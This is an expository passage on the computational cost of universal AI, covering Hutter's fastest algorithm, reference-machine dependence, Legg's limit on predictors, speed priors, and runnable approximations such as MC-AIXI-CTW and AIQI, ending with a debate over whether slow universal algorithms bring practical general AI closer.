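The other two terms contain the exponential constants. The constant $d_p$ is $40 \cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}$, where $\ell$ is length in bits, but it multiplies only the time needed to calculate the limit, which is often a tiny part of the work. For multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, for example, the limit is a short formula in $n$. The constant $c_p$ accounts for the time process A spends searching, and is about $40 \cdot 2^{L+1} \cdot L^2$ for a proof of $L$ bits, up to a further constant.

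Suppose, very optimistically, that 600 bits are enough to prove that some new method of matrix multiplication is correct and fast. Then $c_p$ is about $10^{188}$ steps, far more than the roughly $10^{120}$ operations the universe can have performed so far. The school method takes about $2n^3$ steps to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices, so it would be quicker than Hutter's algorithm on every matrix with fewer than about $10^{125}$ entries, which is more than anyone could store.

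Process A doesn't depend on the input, so someone who uses the algorithm repeatedly incurs $c_p$ only once. Hutter acknowledges that $c_p$ is very large, and suggests that his result could serve as another warning against $O(\cdot)$ notation, which leaves such constants out. He hopes that good theorem provers could replace the blind search. More speculatively, he mentions "holographic" proofs, which a computer can sometimes check exponentially faster, and says that they would reduce both constants to their logarithms. That seems too hopeful for $c_p$, which is large mainly because there are so many candidate proofs, and checking each one faster doesn't reduce their number.

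The factor of 5 also requires a time limit that is quick to calculate. For many complicated programs, the only way to find out how long they take is to run them. The limit then takes as long to calculate as the answer, and the overall factor becomes $d_p + 5$, which is exponential in the length of the program. Hutter says the theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems.

This matters for AI because much of what people want from an intelligent agent has no formal specification. AIXI's formula is a formal specification, but no program computes AIXI, so process A would search forever. AIXItl could also serve as the specification, and the algorithm would then look for faster programs that provably choose the same actions as AIXItl. The theorem does not establish whether such programs exist.

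### Choosing a better programming language

All these constants depend on the length of programs, which depends on the language they are written in. As the previous section explained, a language makes useful programs short only if its designer already knows which programs are useful. There are also only about two million strings of 20 bits or fewer, so making some programs that short makes others longer.

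A standard result, the invariance theorem, limits how much the choice of language can matter. For universal machines $U$ and $V$ and any string $s$,

$$K_U(s) \le K_U(V) + K_V(s)$$

where $K_U(s)$ is the complexity of $s$ measured on $U$, and $K_U(V)$ is the length of the shortest interpreter that makes $U$ behave like $V$. The proof is to put this interpreter in front of the shortest program for $s$ on $V$. The interpreter's length is an additive constant, because it is the same for every $s$.

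Müller shows in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* how large that constant can be. He takes an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million random bits, and defines a second machine that prints this string when its input is 0. If the input starts with a 1, the second machine passes the rest to the ordinary one. On the second machine, the complexity of the random string falls from about a million bits to one, while every other program becomes one bit longer. The ordinary machine can simulate the second one only with an interpreter that contains the whole string.

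In a search over programs, an additive constant in program length becomes a multiplicative constant in running time. Moving to a language whose interpreter takes 1,000 bits can change the running time of Levin search by a factor of $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. The invariance theorem therefore doesn't show that the choice of language is unimportant in practice.

The theorem is more reassuring for prediction. *Law without law* (2017) explains that the probabilities two universal machines assign to a string differ by at most a constant factor. Solomonoff's error bound grows in proportion to the complexity of the source, so changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed amount to it, even over an infinite sequence.

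### Why the invariance theorem doesn't protect AIXI

An agent, unlike a predictor, may never recover from a bad prior, as in the earlier example in which AIXI never presses the right button. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy they choose:

1. Take an ordinary universal prior, and pick a policy, such as always pressing the same button.
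2. Add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, this environment pays nothing from then on.
3. Give the new environment ten times the weight of the ordinary prior, so that their shares are 10/11 and 1/11.

While the agent follows the policy, both parts make identical predictions, so no observation can change their shares. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, deviating has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore stays with the policy as long as the policy's expected value is above 0.1, even if another policy would earn close to 1.

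Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward for each correct prediction, and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would also get a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. With a horizon of one cycle, it would predict well, because a threat to future rewards would not affect it.

The invariance theorem applies to the machine behind this prior, and the constants are small. With the numbers above, four extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the interpreter has to include descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and the number 0.1, so it is also short if the policy is simple. Two reference machines can therefore be close by the theorem's standard and still produce agents that behave completely differently.

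Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference" prior, under which an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles considers all actions equally good. The prior comes from a universal machine whose programs each start with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's actions. This machine is easier to reject as unnatural, because even its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits.

### The search for a natural reference machine

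If some reference machine were the natural choice, researchers could agree on it and dismiss the dogmatic ones as artificial. Müller tried to define naturalness mathematically, starting from the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate, as in his example with the million random bits.

He considered a random walk through all universal machines. Feeding random bits to a machine will sometimes turn it into an interpreter for another, so the walk moves from machine to machine. If the walk spent a definite fraction of its time at each machine in the long run, these fractions could measure how natural each machine is.

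Müller proved that no such fractions exist. He constructed an endless chain of machines in which the first turns into its successor with probability 1/2, the next with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that enters the chain has at least that chance of following it forever, in which case it never settles into a stable pattern.

The long-run fractions do exist for some restricted sets of machines, but then someone has to choose the set. Müller shows that no set can be uniquely natural, because systematically relabeling the outputs of all its machines, for example by swapping every 0 and 1, gives a set that satisfies the mathematical conditions equally well. He argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into the same ambiguity.

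*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests thinking about encodings instead. Choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing an encoding scheme, and it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural. But Müller's objection applies here too. A description of a box of gas could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and the complexity of a given state may depend on the order.

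Müller's argument leaves open whether some machines are better than others for a particular purpose. People who know something about the world can reasonably prefer a language that describes it briefly, but that preference comes from their knowledge and can't be derived from mathematics alone.

### Legg's limit on simple predictors

Legg shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no single short algorithm can learn every sequence, even with unlimited computing time and data. Such an algorithm might have made an exponential search unnecessary. In Legg's setting, a predictor reads the bits so far and guesses the next one, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors.

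The proof starts from any computable predictor $p$ and defines a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what $p$ predicts, so $p$ never learns it. But a program for the sequence needs only a copy of $p$ and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than $p$. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about $n$ bits.

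Legg's limit applies only to predictors that learn every sequence up to a certain complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever.

He also shows that the limit is nearly exact, because a predictor of about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits is enough. The predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits and follows one that agrees with the data. Some programs get stuck, and to determine when to stop waiting for them, the predictor must include the number of programs that go on producing output forever. That number takes about $n$ bits to write down, which is most of the predictor's length, and no algorithm can compute it for every $n$.

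A short predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$-th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to produce once $n$ is large enough. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and again predicts with one that fits them. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore extremely slow to compute, and Legg's result doesn't rule out a compact program that can learn any pattern a real computer could produce. But this predictor needs about $2^{2n+2}$ steps per prediction, so a supercomputer working for a year could make a prediction from at most 41 bits of data.

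The argument also works if complexity includes computing time. A predictor that takes $T$ steps per bit will fail on some sequence that takes only slightly more than $T$ steps per bit to generate. So even a very good short algorithm with a practical running time will fail to predict some simple and fairly fast sources. Whether these failures matter depends on whether such sources exist in the real world.

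Legg argues that the same limits hold for agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict the effects of their actions. He also shows that beyond some complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of language and logic, we can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity, even though such predictors exist. He concludes that developing very general methods must eventually become mainly experimental. This conclusion is awkward for AIXItl and Hutter's fastest algorithm, which accept only programs that come with a proof, although Legg's theorem doesn't apply to them directly because the proofs they need are about other properties.

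### The speed prior, UCAI and quantum search

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior in 2002 as a computable alternative to Solomonoff's prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike analyse it and their own variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). Their variant gives an $n$-bit program that takes $t$ steps a weight of $2^{-n}/t$, so running for a million steps reduces a program's weight about as much as adding 20 bits to its length.

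If a deterministic sequence can be computed in polynomial time, the number of errors their variant makes in predicting it grows at most logarithmically with the number of bits. For random sources whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, the variant also does nearly as well as a predictor that knows the source. In return, it loses Solomonoff's guarantee for slower sources, and it still takes far too much computation. Their best general method takes doubly exponential time, and they prove that no polynomial-time method exists.

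Schmidhuber's original prior takes exponential time to compute in general, but only polynomial time on sequences computable in polynomial time. Even the polynomial bound includes Levin's constant, because the algorithm behind this prior uses the same phases as the table above, so an $n$-bit program that needs $t$ steps first finishes in a phase of about $2^n \cdot t$ steps. Filan and colleagues left open how well this prior predicts random sources.

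Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, instead takes environment programs from a language in which every program is certain to finish, such as a typed lambda calculus. His agent, Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), therefore needs no time limit. It also needs no length limit, because it computes the infinite sum over programs digit by digit, to whatever precision a decision requires. Exact ties between actions would still make it run forever, so Katayama adds random digits to the weights, which makes the probability of a tie zero.

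UCAI is thus an exactly computable agent with infinitely many hypotheses. However, a language in which every program finishes can't express its own interpreter, so UCAI has no hypothesis for an environment that contains a computer able to run every program in the language. Katayama claims that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl, but this claim treats AIXItl's limits as limits on environments. It therefore compares UCAI with the limited-environment agent that Hutter rejected.

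UCAI has the same running-time problem as AIXItl, as Rathi notes. Each decision still requires a search through all possible futures up to the horizon, and more precision means running more and longer programs.

Quantum computers could reduce the exponent. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies a simplified speed prior that uses only $n$-bit programs to predict from $n$ bits of data. Computing this prior takes on the order of $n^4 \cdot 2^n$ steps on an ordinary computer, but on the order of $n^4 \cdot 2^{n/2}$ with a quantum algorithm that counts the programs that fit the data.

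If we ignore constants and assume that both machines run $10^{18}$ steps per second, which is very generous to the quantum computer, the quantum computer would take about 31 hours on 100 bits of data and the ordinary computer would take four trillion years. On 200 bits, the quantum computer would take sixteen times as long as the ordinary computer takes on 100.

Catt and Hutter doubt that a much larger speed-up is possible. They suspect, but have not proved, that computing this prior is as hard as any problem of counting the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They also tried estimating the count from repeated quantum measurements, but this would be slower than using an ordinary computer. The probabilities can be as small as $2^{-n}$, so measuring them accurately enough would take about $2^{2n}$ repetitions, which more than cancels the apparent exponential speed-up.

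For AIXItl, a quantum search would at best reduce the factor to about $2^{l/2}$, as considered in the previous section. With the 18,000-bit learning algorithm, the factor would still be about $10^{2{,}700}$.

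## MC-AIXI-CTW and later approximations that run

The universal algorithms described so far consider a vast range of programs, and each requires an exponential amount of computation at some point. An agent that considers a narrower range of hypotheses can avoid this. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes such an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, which ran on an ordinary workstation and on some tasks needed only a tenth of a second to choose an action.

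MC-AIXI-CTW replaces AIXI's sum over environment programs with context tree weighting (CTW), and its search through possible futures with random sampling (Monte Carlo, or MC).

### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting is a data compression method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995. It predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits just before it. Its hypotheses are trees of depth at most $D$, whose branches can differ in length. To make a prediction with a tree, one starts at the root and branches on the last bit, then on the bit before that, and so on until one reaches a leaf.

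Each leaf has its own running estimate of the next bit. If a leaf has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, its probability that the next bit is a 1 is

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

The estimated probability that the next bit is a one is 1/2 at the start and 5/6 after two ones and no zeros. Larger trees get less weight, much as longer programs do in the universal prior.

With $D = 2$ there are only five trees. Suppose the sequence so far is 010101. The first two bits serve only as context, so the trees predict the remaining four, 0101.

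| Past bits the tree uses | Weight | Probability it gives to 0101 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/128 | 6/512 |
| The last bit | 1/8 | 9/64 | 9/512 |
| The last bit, and the one before if the last was 0 | 1/8 | 9/64 | 9/512 |
| The last bit, and the one before if the last was 1 | 1/8 | 9/64 | 9/512 |
| Always the last two bits | 1/8 | 9/64 | 9/512 |

The products add up to 42/512. The tree that uses no past bits now has 1/7 of the total weight, down from 1/2, and the other four share 6/7. That tree gives a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is 0, and the others give 5/6. The weighted average probability of a 0 is 11/14, or about 79%.

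The trees soon become too numerous to list. There are 26 trees of depth up to 3, 677 up to depth 4 and 458,330 up to depth 5. Each number is one more than the square of the one before. There are about $10^{181}$ trees up to depth 10. At depth 32, the smallest that Veness and colleagues used, the number has about 760 million digits.

Context tree weighting gets the same average without listing them. It stores one full tree of depth $D$ and gives every node the value

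$$P = \tfrac12 P_{\text{own}} + \tfrac12 P_0 P_1$$

where $P_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the node's own estimate gives to the bits seen in its context, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the values of the two nodes below it. At the maximum depth, $P$ is just $P_{\text{own}}$.

In the example, the node for "the last bit was 1" has recorded two zeros, so its own probability is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. One of the nodes below it has recorded the same two zeros and the other has recorded nothing, so their product is also 3/8, which makes $P$ 3/8 as well. The node for "the last bit was 0" has the same value. At the root, $P$ is 1/2 × 3/128 + 1/2 × 3/8 × 3/8 = 42/512. This matches the table because multiplying out $P_0 P_1$ produces every combination of a smaller tree on one side with a smaller tree on the other.

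A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to the bottom, which is three nodes in this example and 33 at depth 32. The method therefore takes about $D$ steps per bit to compute an exact average over a number of hypotheses that is doubly exponential in $D$.

To use this in an agent, Veness and colleagues add the agent's actions to the context without predicting them, and keep a separate tree for each bit of the percept. In their largest task, with 24-bit percepts and $D = 96$, learning from one cycle takes about 2,600 node updates.

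If the environment depends in a fixed way on a short enough stretch of recent history, the agent's total squared prediction error grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles. But the trees can't represent anything that depends on older bits. Suppose a reward arrives every 1,000 cycles and the cycles in between look the same. AIXI could learn this pattern because a short program can count to 1,000, but a tree whose context covers only the last 20 cycles can't tell cycle 500 from cycle 999.

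### Planning by sampling

Planning still takes a lot of computation when the hypotheses are restricted, because a full search covers (actions × percepts)$^h$ futures for a horizon of $h$ cycles. A small grid with four actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 12 has $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, futures. In the largest task, a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, the encoding allows $2^{26}$ combinations of action and percept per cycle. Looking four cycles ahead gives about $2 \times 10^{31}$ futures, and a supercomputer that examined $10^{18}$ per second would take about 640,000 years to choose one move.

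Veness and colleagues instead use an algorithm they call ρUCT, which extends a sampling method that was already successful in computer Go. It builds a tree of possible futures gradually, through repeated simulations:

1. Start from the present and move through the futures already in the tree. Choose each action with the rule below, and draw each percept at random from the context tree predictions.
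2. On reaching a future that isn't in the tree yet, add it.
3. Continue from there with random actions and randomly drawn percepts until the horizon.
4. Add up the rewards, and update the average reward at every point along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. During the simulations, the rule for choosing an action $a$ is to pick the one with the highest score

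$$\frac{\hat V(a)}{h(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}}$$

Here $\hat V(a)$ is the average total reward after $a$, rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $T$ is the number of simulations that have reached this decision, and $T_a$ is the number of those that took $a$. The constant $C$ sets how strongly the rule favours less-tried actions.

Suppose that after 100 simulations, left has a scaled average of 0.6 from 90 tries and right has 0.4 from 10 tries. With $C = 1$, left scores 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and right scores 0.4 + 0.68 = 1.08, so the next simulation tries right. The search tries promising actions in most simulations, but it returns to every action from time to time.

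For Pac-Man, running 500 simulations of four cycles each requires roughly five million node updates. The agent must then undo these updates so that it does not treat simulated percepts as evidence, and undoing them takes about five million more operations.

ρUCT's estimates converge to those of the full search as the number of simulations grows. There is no such guarantee after 500 simulations, and the agent could miss a plan that yields reward only if every step is right, because random continuations will rarely complete it.

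### What the agent learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small tasks and on Pac-Man, without giving it the rules. The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed to perform at or near the optimum on the small tasks, running on a workstation with two quad-core processors.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action | Average reward per cycle |
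|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze: find one of four cells when all observations look the same | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze: find cheese, seeing only the adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger: listen for the tiger, then open the other door | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger: listen while seated, then stand up and open a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
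| 4×4 grid: find a corner without useful observations | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In Kuhn poker, the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, and the agent's best possible average reward is 1/18, or about 0.056. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock whenever it wins with rock, and otherwise plays at random. The best response is to play scissors until it loses to rock, and then play paper. The agent matched this strategy's average reward of 0.25 per round.

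These scores come from test periods without random exploration. During learning, the agent initially acted at random 90% to 99.99% of the time, depending on the task, and gradually did so less often. AIXI doesn't need random exploration, because its long-term planning already accounts for the value of information. MC-AIXI-CTW plans only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, which is often too short for that value to appear.

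Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree groups histories into states and splits a state when statistical tests suggest it should. Active-LZ is based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a relative of the method used in zip files. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task where a comparison was possible. U-Tree performed well on most of them, but its statistical tests limited it to about 50,000 cycles in two days of training. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it couldn't play tic-tac-toe at all because it has to go through every possible percept in each cycle. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own. A better implementation might have narrowed the gap.

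"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" also replaced ρUCT with a simpler planner that tries each possible first action and then continues at random. The simpler planner did about as well on six of the eight tasks, but worse on rock-paper-scissors (0.20 instead of 0.25) and Extended Tiger (−0.97 instead of 3.97). Most of these tasks therefore tested the agent's learning more than its planning.

Pac-Man was much harder. The game has about $10^{60}$ possible states, and the agent could detect only nearby walls, whether ghosts or food were in its line of sight, whether food was within a few steps, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid running into walls, find food and flee from ghosts. Its scores rose with both experience and search effort, but nobody knows the optimal score.

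The agent didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. This may be less of a failure than it sounds, because Veness and colleagues list no reward for catching a ghost. The agent also sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. The size of its context could explain this. Each cycle takes 26 bits, so the 96-bit context covers fewer than four cycles and, in a long corridor, soon contains only observations of the corridor.

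### Computing power doesn't replace data

A conference paper from the same project, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), claimed that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* presented MC-AIXI-CTW as an efficient approximation of AIXI, just as context tree weighting is of Solomonoff's method.

Veness was more cautious when he later discussed the agent with someone who had tried it. The user reported that it worked only on toy problems with carefully prepared data. He predicted that even 100 years of Moore's law wouldn't enable it to distinguish two faces in image files.

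Veness replied that that much extra computing power would improve the agent significantly, but he agreed about the images. He explained that with a reasonable amount of data, the agent can use only very simple structure, and without such structure it does little better than rote learning. He added that it would never come anywhere near the full power of Solomonoff induction. According to the 2010 paper, the agent couldn't cope with real-world images or audio, and it would need prohibitive amounts of experience whenever accurate prediction requires a large tree.

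Some simple rules require enormous trees. Suppose each observation consists of 20 random bits, and the reward is 1 if the number of ones is odd. A short program can state this rule, but a tree needs $2^{20}$ leaves. It has to branch on all 20 bits, because leaving out even one makes the reward look like a coin flip. The agent would have to learn the reward for each of about a million combinations separately, and a faster computer wouldn't reduce the number of cycles this takes.

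For this agent, part of the exponential growth thus shifts from computing time to the amount of data needed. Veness and colleagues prove an error bound that grows roughly in proportion to the number of leaves in the tree that describes the environment.

An agent could keep all programs as hypotheses and sample from them. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) proposes an agent of this kind, which uses statistical estimates where AIXItl uses proofs. But with sampling alone, the expected number of draws needed to find a particular program still grows exponentially with its length. A particular 60-bit program comes up only about once in $10^{18}$ random draws from the universal prior, so the method also needs a way to find good programs faster than chance.

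### Better questions about the history

A tree that can branch on whether the number of ones was odd, instead of on single bits, needs only two leaves to represent the parity rule. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) applies this idea in an agent called Φ-AIXI-CTW. Its trees can branch on predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the whole history. The designer writes the predicates in a formal logic, so they can express background knowledge and refer to events long ago.

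A large set of predicates would make the trees unmanageable, so the agent first selects those that help predict rewards. It repeatedly takes a small random sample of predicates, removes any that make no difference to the prediction within that sample, and keeps those that usually remain. It then applies tree weighting to the values of the selected predicates, and uses ρUCT to plan.

The main test was controlling a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections, taken from an email dataset. Each person had one of four infection statuses and one of three immunity levels, giving more than $10^{1200}$ possible states. The agent saw only test results, and some people were untested. In each cycle it could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the network, or quarantine some share of it. Both measures started with the people most central to the network. Infections and interventions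 reduced the agent's reward, and ending the epidemic earned a bonus.

Starting from 1,489 predicates, the agent learned sensible strategies. When vaccines were weak, it quarantined people almost all the time and quickly ended the epidemic. When vaccines were strong, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined only at certain moments. U-Tree and another tree-based learner, PARSS-DT, had the same predicates but did not improve with training.

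The agent didn't learn that vaccinating someone more than twice is useless, because its predicates mostly described the current infection rate and contained too little information about past vaccinations. Its performance also depended heavily on the choice of predicates. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues selected them with a standard statistical method instead, performance got worse during training.

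If the designer leaves out an important predicate, more data won't help. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) therefore introduces DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that a person can add new models to while it runs. The agent keeps a set of models, each a mixture of trees over some predicates, and weights them by how well they have predicted rewards. A new model starts with the weight it would have if it had predicted as well as the whole set up to that point, so adding it late doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

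In the experiments, a program played the part of the human. Every 4,000 steps, it replaced the lowest-weight model with a new one that had learned from the previous 4,000 steps. At first only 5% of a model's predicates were useful, and this share rose by five percentage points with each replacement.

DynamicHedgeAIXI did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT on epidemic control and on a small taxi task, which involved picking up and delivering a passenger on a 2×5 grid. It also improved faster than a version in which each new model inherited the weight of the one it replaced. In rock-paper-scissors, U-Tree was more stable because two predicates describe the game completely and it found them quickly, but DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually reached optimal play.

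These results show that the agent can use better models when it gets them, but not how often a real expert could supply them. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter concede that their approach shifts a "huge burden of learning" to the human. The agent plans separately within each model, as if that model were correct, and averages the results. So, unlike in AIXI, an action gets no credit for revealing which model is right.

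Tree weighting can handle other kinds of hypotheses too. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) uses it to choose among slot machines whose odds sometimes change abruptly. Each hypothesis is a way of dividing time into stable periods. The number of hypotheses grows exponentially with time, but the method needs only about 20 steps per cycle for the first million cycles. Unlike MC-AIXI-CTW's trees, it allows for sudden changes. However, the slot machine problem requires no planning, because pulling one lever doesn't affect what happens later.

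### Learning instead of searching

The agents above, apart from the slot machine method, still simulate futures before every action. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a universal agent, Self-AIXI, that avoids AIXI's search. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every future step, so it has to work out what those actions are. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own future actions from its past ones, using a weighted mixture of policies. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will later act as predicted.

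At first these predictions describe an agent that acts poorly. But choosing the best current action makes the agent slightly better than predicted. The predictions then adjust to the improved behavior, and the agent uses them to choose its next actions. Catt and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, which trains a neural network on the results of its own planning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI could refine its estimates gradually from experience but still has to explore enough to learn how the environment works.

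Catt and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* removes those assumptions for a version that sometimes explores at random and is only nearly optimal. The mixture of policies is also circular, because it should include Self-AIXI's own policy, which depends on the mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* handles this with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Self-AIXI removes the search from AIXI's definition but keeps the universal mixture, so no computer can run it either.

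The main contribution of *A Model-Free Universal AI* is another agent, AIQI. Instead of modeling the environment, AIQI predicts the total reward over the next $H$ cycles for each possible action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. It finds out the true total only $H$ cycles later, so it uses several predictors in turn, and each gets the true total for its last prediction before it has to predict again.

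The ideal version of AIQI is incomputable, but AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting to predict the totals, runs on an ordinary computer. On the 4×4 grid, it looks 12 cycles ahead and divides the possible totals into 13 levels. With four actions, it calculates 52 probabilities per decision, while a full search would cover 69 billion futures.

The 2026 experiments compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs each. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for a given amount of computing time on all three. But to keep the running time manageable, MC-AIXI-CTW got only 200 simulations per action in the two games and 40 on the grid, and it stopped after 10,000 cycles, while AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000. In the original experiments, MC-AIXI-CTW had needed 5,000 simulations for near-optimal rock-paper-scissors and five million cycles for Kuhn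 poker. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether AIQI-CTW learns more from the same amount of experience or performs better in the end.

AIQI also lacks one of AIXI's guarantees, because it can misjudge actions when it learns from another agent's history. Suppose a task has ten steps. Choosing A every time earns 1, starting with A but later choosing anything else earns 0, and starting with B earns 0.2 whatever follows. If the earlier agent kept choosing A to the end in only 10% of the attempts it started with A, then starting with A earned 0.1 on average. AIQI would take over believing that B is the better first choice, however long the history was. An agent that had learned the rules of the task could work out that choosing A every time earns more. AIQI can eventually correct the mistake through its own exploration.

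### What each agent gave up

None of the runnable agents has a hypothesis for every computable environment, and all of them use tree weighting to average over the hypotheses they have. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still cites the agent of Veness and colleagues as its example of a practical approximation. Later agents extend it in different ways, each with its own drawbacks.

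| Agent | Hypotheses | How it chooses actions | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Trees over the most recent bits | Samples possible futures and sometimes explores at random | Patterns that depend on older bits or need very large trees |
| Φ-AIXI-CTW | Trees over selected predicates | Samples possible futures and sometimes explores at random | Patterns that its predicates don't capture |
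| DynamicHedgeAIXI | A changing set of tree mixtures | Plans within each mixture and averages the results | Independence from human help, and the value of finding out which mixture is right |
| AIQI-CTW | Trees that predict total reward | Takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes explores at random | A model of the environment, and reliable learning from another agent's history |

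## Whether a slow universal algorithm brings a fast one closer

AIXItl could run on an impossibly large computer, and MC-AIXI-CTW already runs on an ordinary one. Some people conclude that the main scientific problem of general AI is behind us and that only efficiency is missing. A commenter argued this in 2014 in a LessWrong thread below *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a post that warns against searching through all possible futures for the most attractive one. The argument goes as follows:

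1. A working general agent exists, although it is hopelessly slow. The commenter meant MC-AIXI-CTW, which anyone can download, and wrote that a planet's worth of computing power would make it superhuman.
2. General intelligence is affordable. Humans have it, and a brain is much smaller than a planet.
3. What separates the slow agent from an affordable one is therefore engineering.

The commenter compared AIXI to the beginnings of quantum mechanics, which led to everyday technology in less than a century. They expected it would take years or decades to build an agent that could write an essay. ChatGPT could write one eight years later, but OpenAI did not build it by speeding up MC-AIXI-CTW.

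The first premise treats two different agents, MC-AIXI-CTW and AIXItl, as one. MC-AIXI-CTW works but isn't general, because it would need far too much data to learn some very simple rules, however fast the computer is (see the previous section). Another commenter, who had written a version of the agent, suspected that even a planet's worth of computing power was too little, mainly because its predictor makes so little use of older bits. AIXItl is much more general, but nobody can run it at a useful size.

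The second premise is true, but it shows only that some intelligent program can run on a practical amount of computation, not that improving AIXI would lead to one. It also covers only the computation needed to run a brain, not the search for its design, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years.

### A loop for every problem

A critic in the thread replied with a parody in which a loop goes through every possible brain, in the form of a computer program, including those of everyone who has ever died, and runs each one for long enough. By the parody's logic, the dead were once alive, so it must be possible for them to live, and resurrecting them is just a matter of engineering.

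The parody has a flaw, because its loop has no test for which brain belonged to which dead person. AIXI's loop does have a test, since it checks each environment program against the history. But the objection also applies to problems that have a test. One can put 30 names in alphabetical order by trying every order until the right one comes up. There are about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ orders, so a supercomputer that checked $10^{18}$ per second could take over eight million years. Merge sort, which sorts short lists and then combines them, needs at most 119 comparisons. Making this search more efficient could not produce merge sort, which depends on a fact the search does not use, that two sorted lists are easy to combine.

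A slow method sometimes leads to a fast one. For decades, the best chess programs were adapted from full search, with rules for skipping unpromising moves and estimates in place of final results. So the existence of a slow algorithm doesn't settle whether a fast one is closer.

Another objection in the thread was that one can describe any goal as what we already have plus whatever is missing. Dividing a problem into parts helps only if no part is as hard as the whole. The critic who wrote the parody argued that an efficient AIXI would need a mathematics package able to find all the necessary shortcuts, and that this package would already have to be far more intelligent than the resulting AI. Hutter's fastest algorithm, described in an earlier section, is in effect such a package, but its search for proofs would take impossibly long, so having a slow algorithm and a general method for speeding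 up algorithms is not enough.

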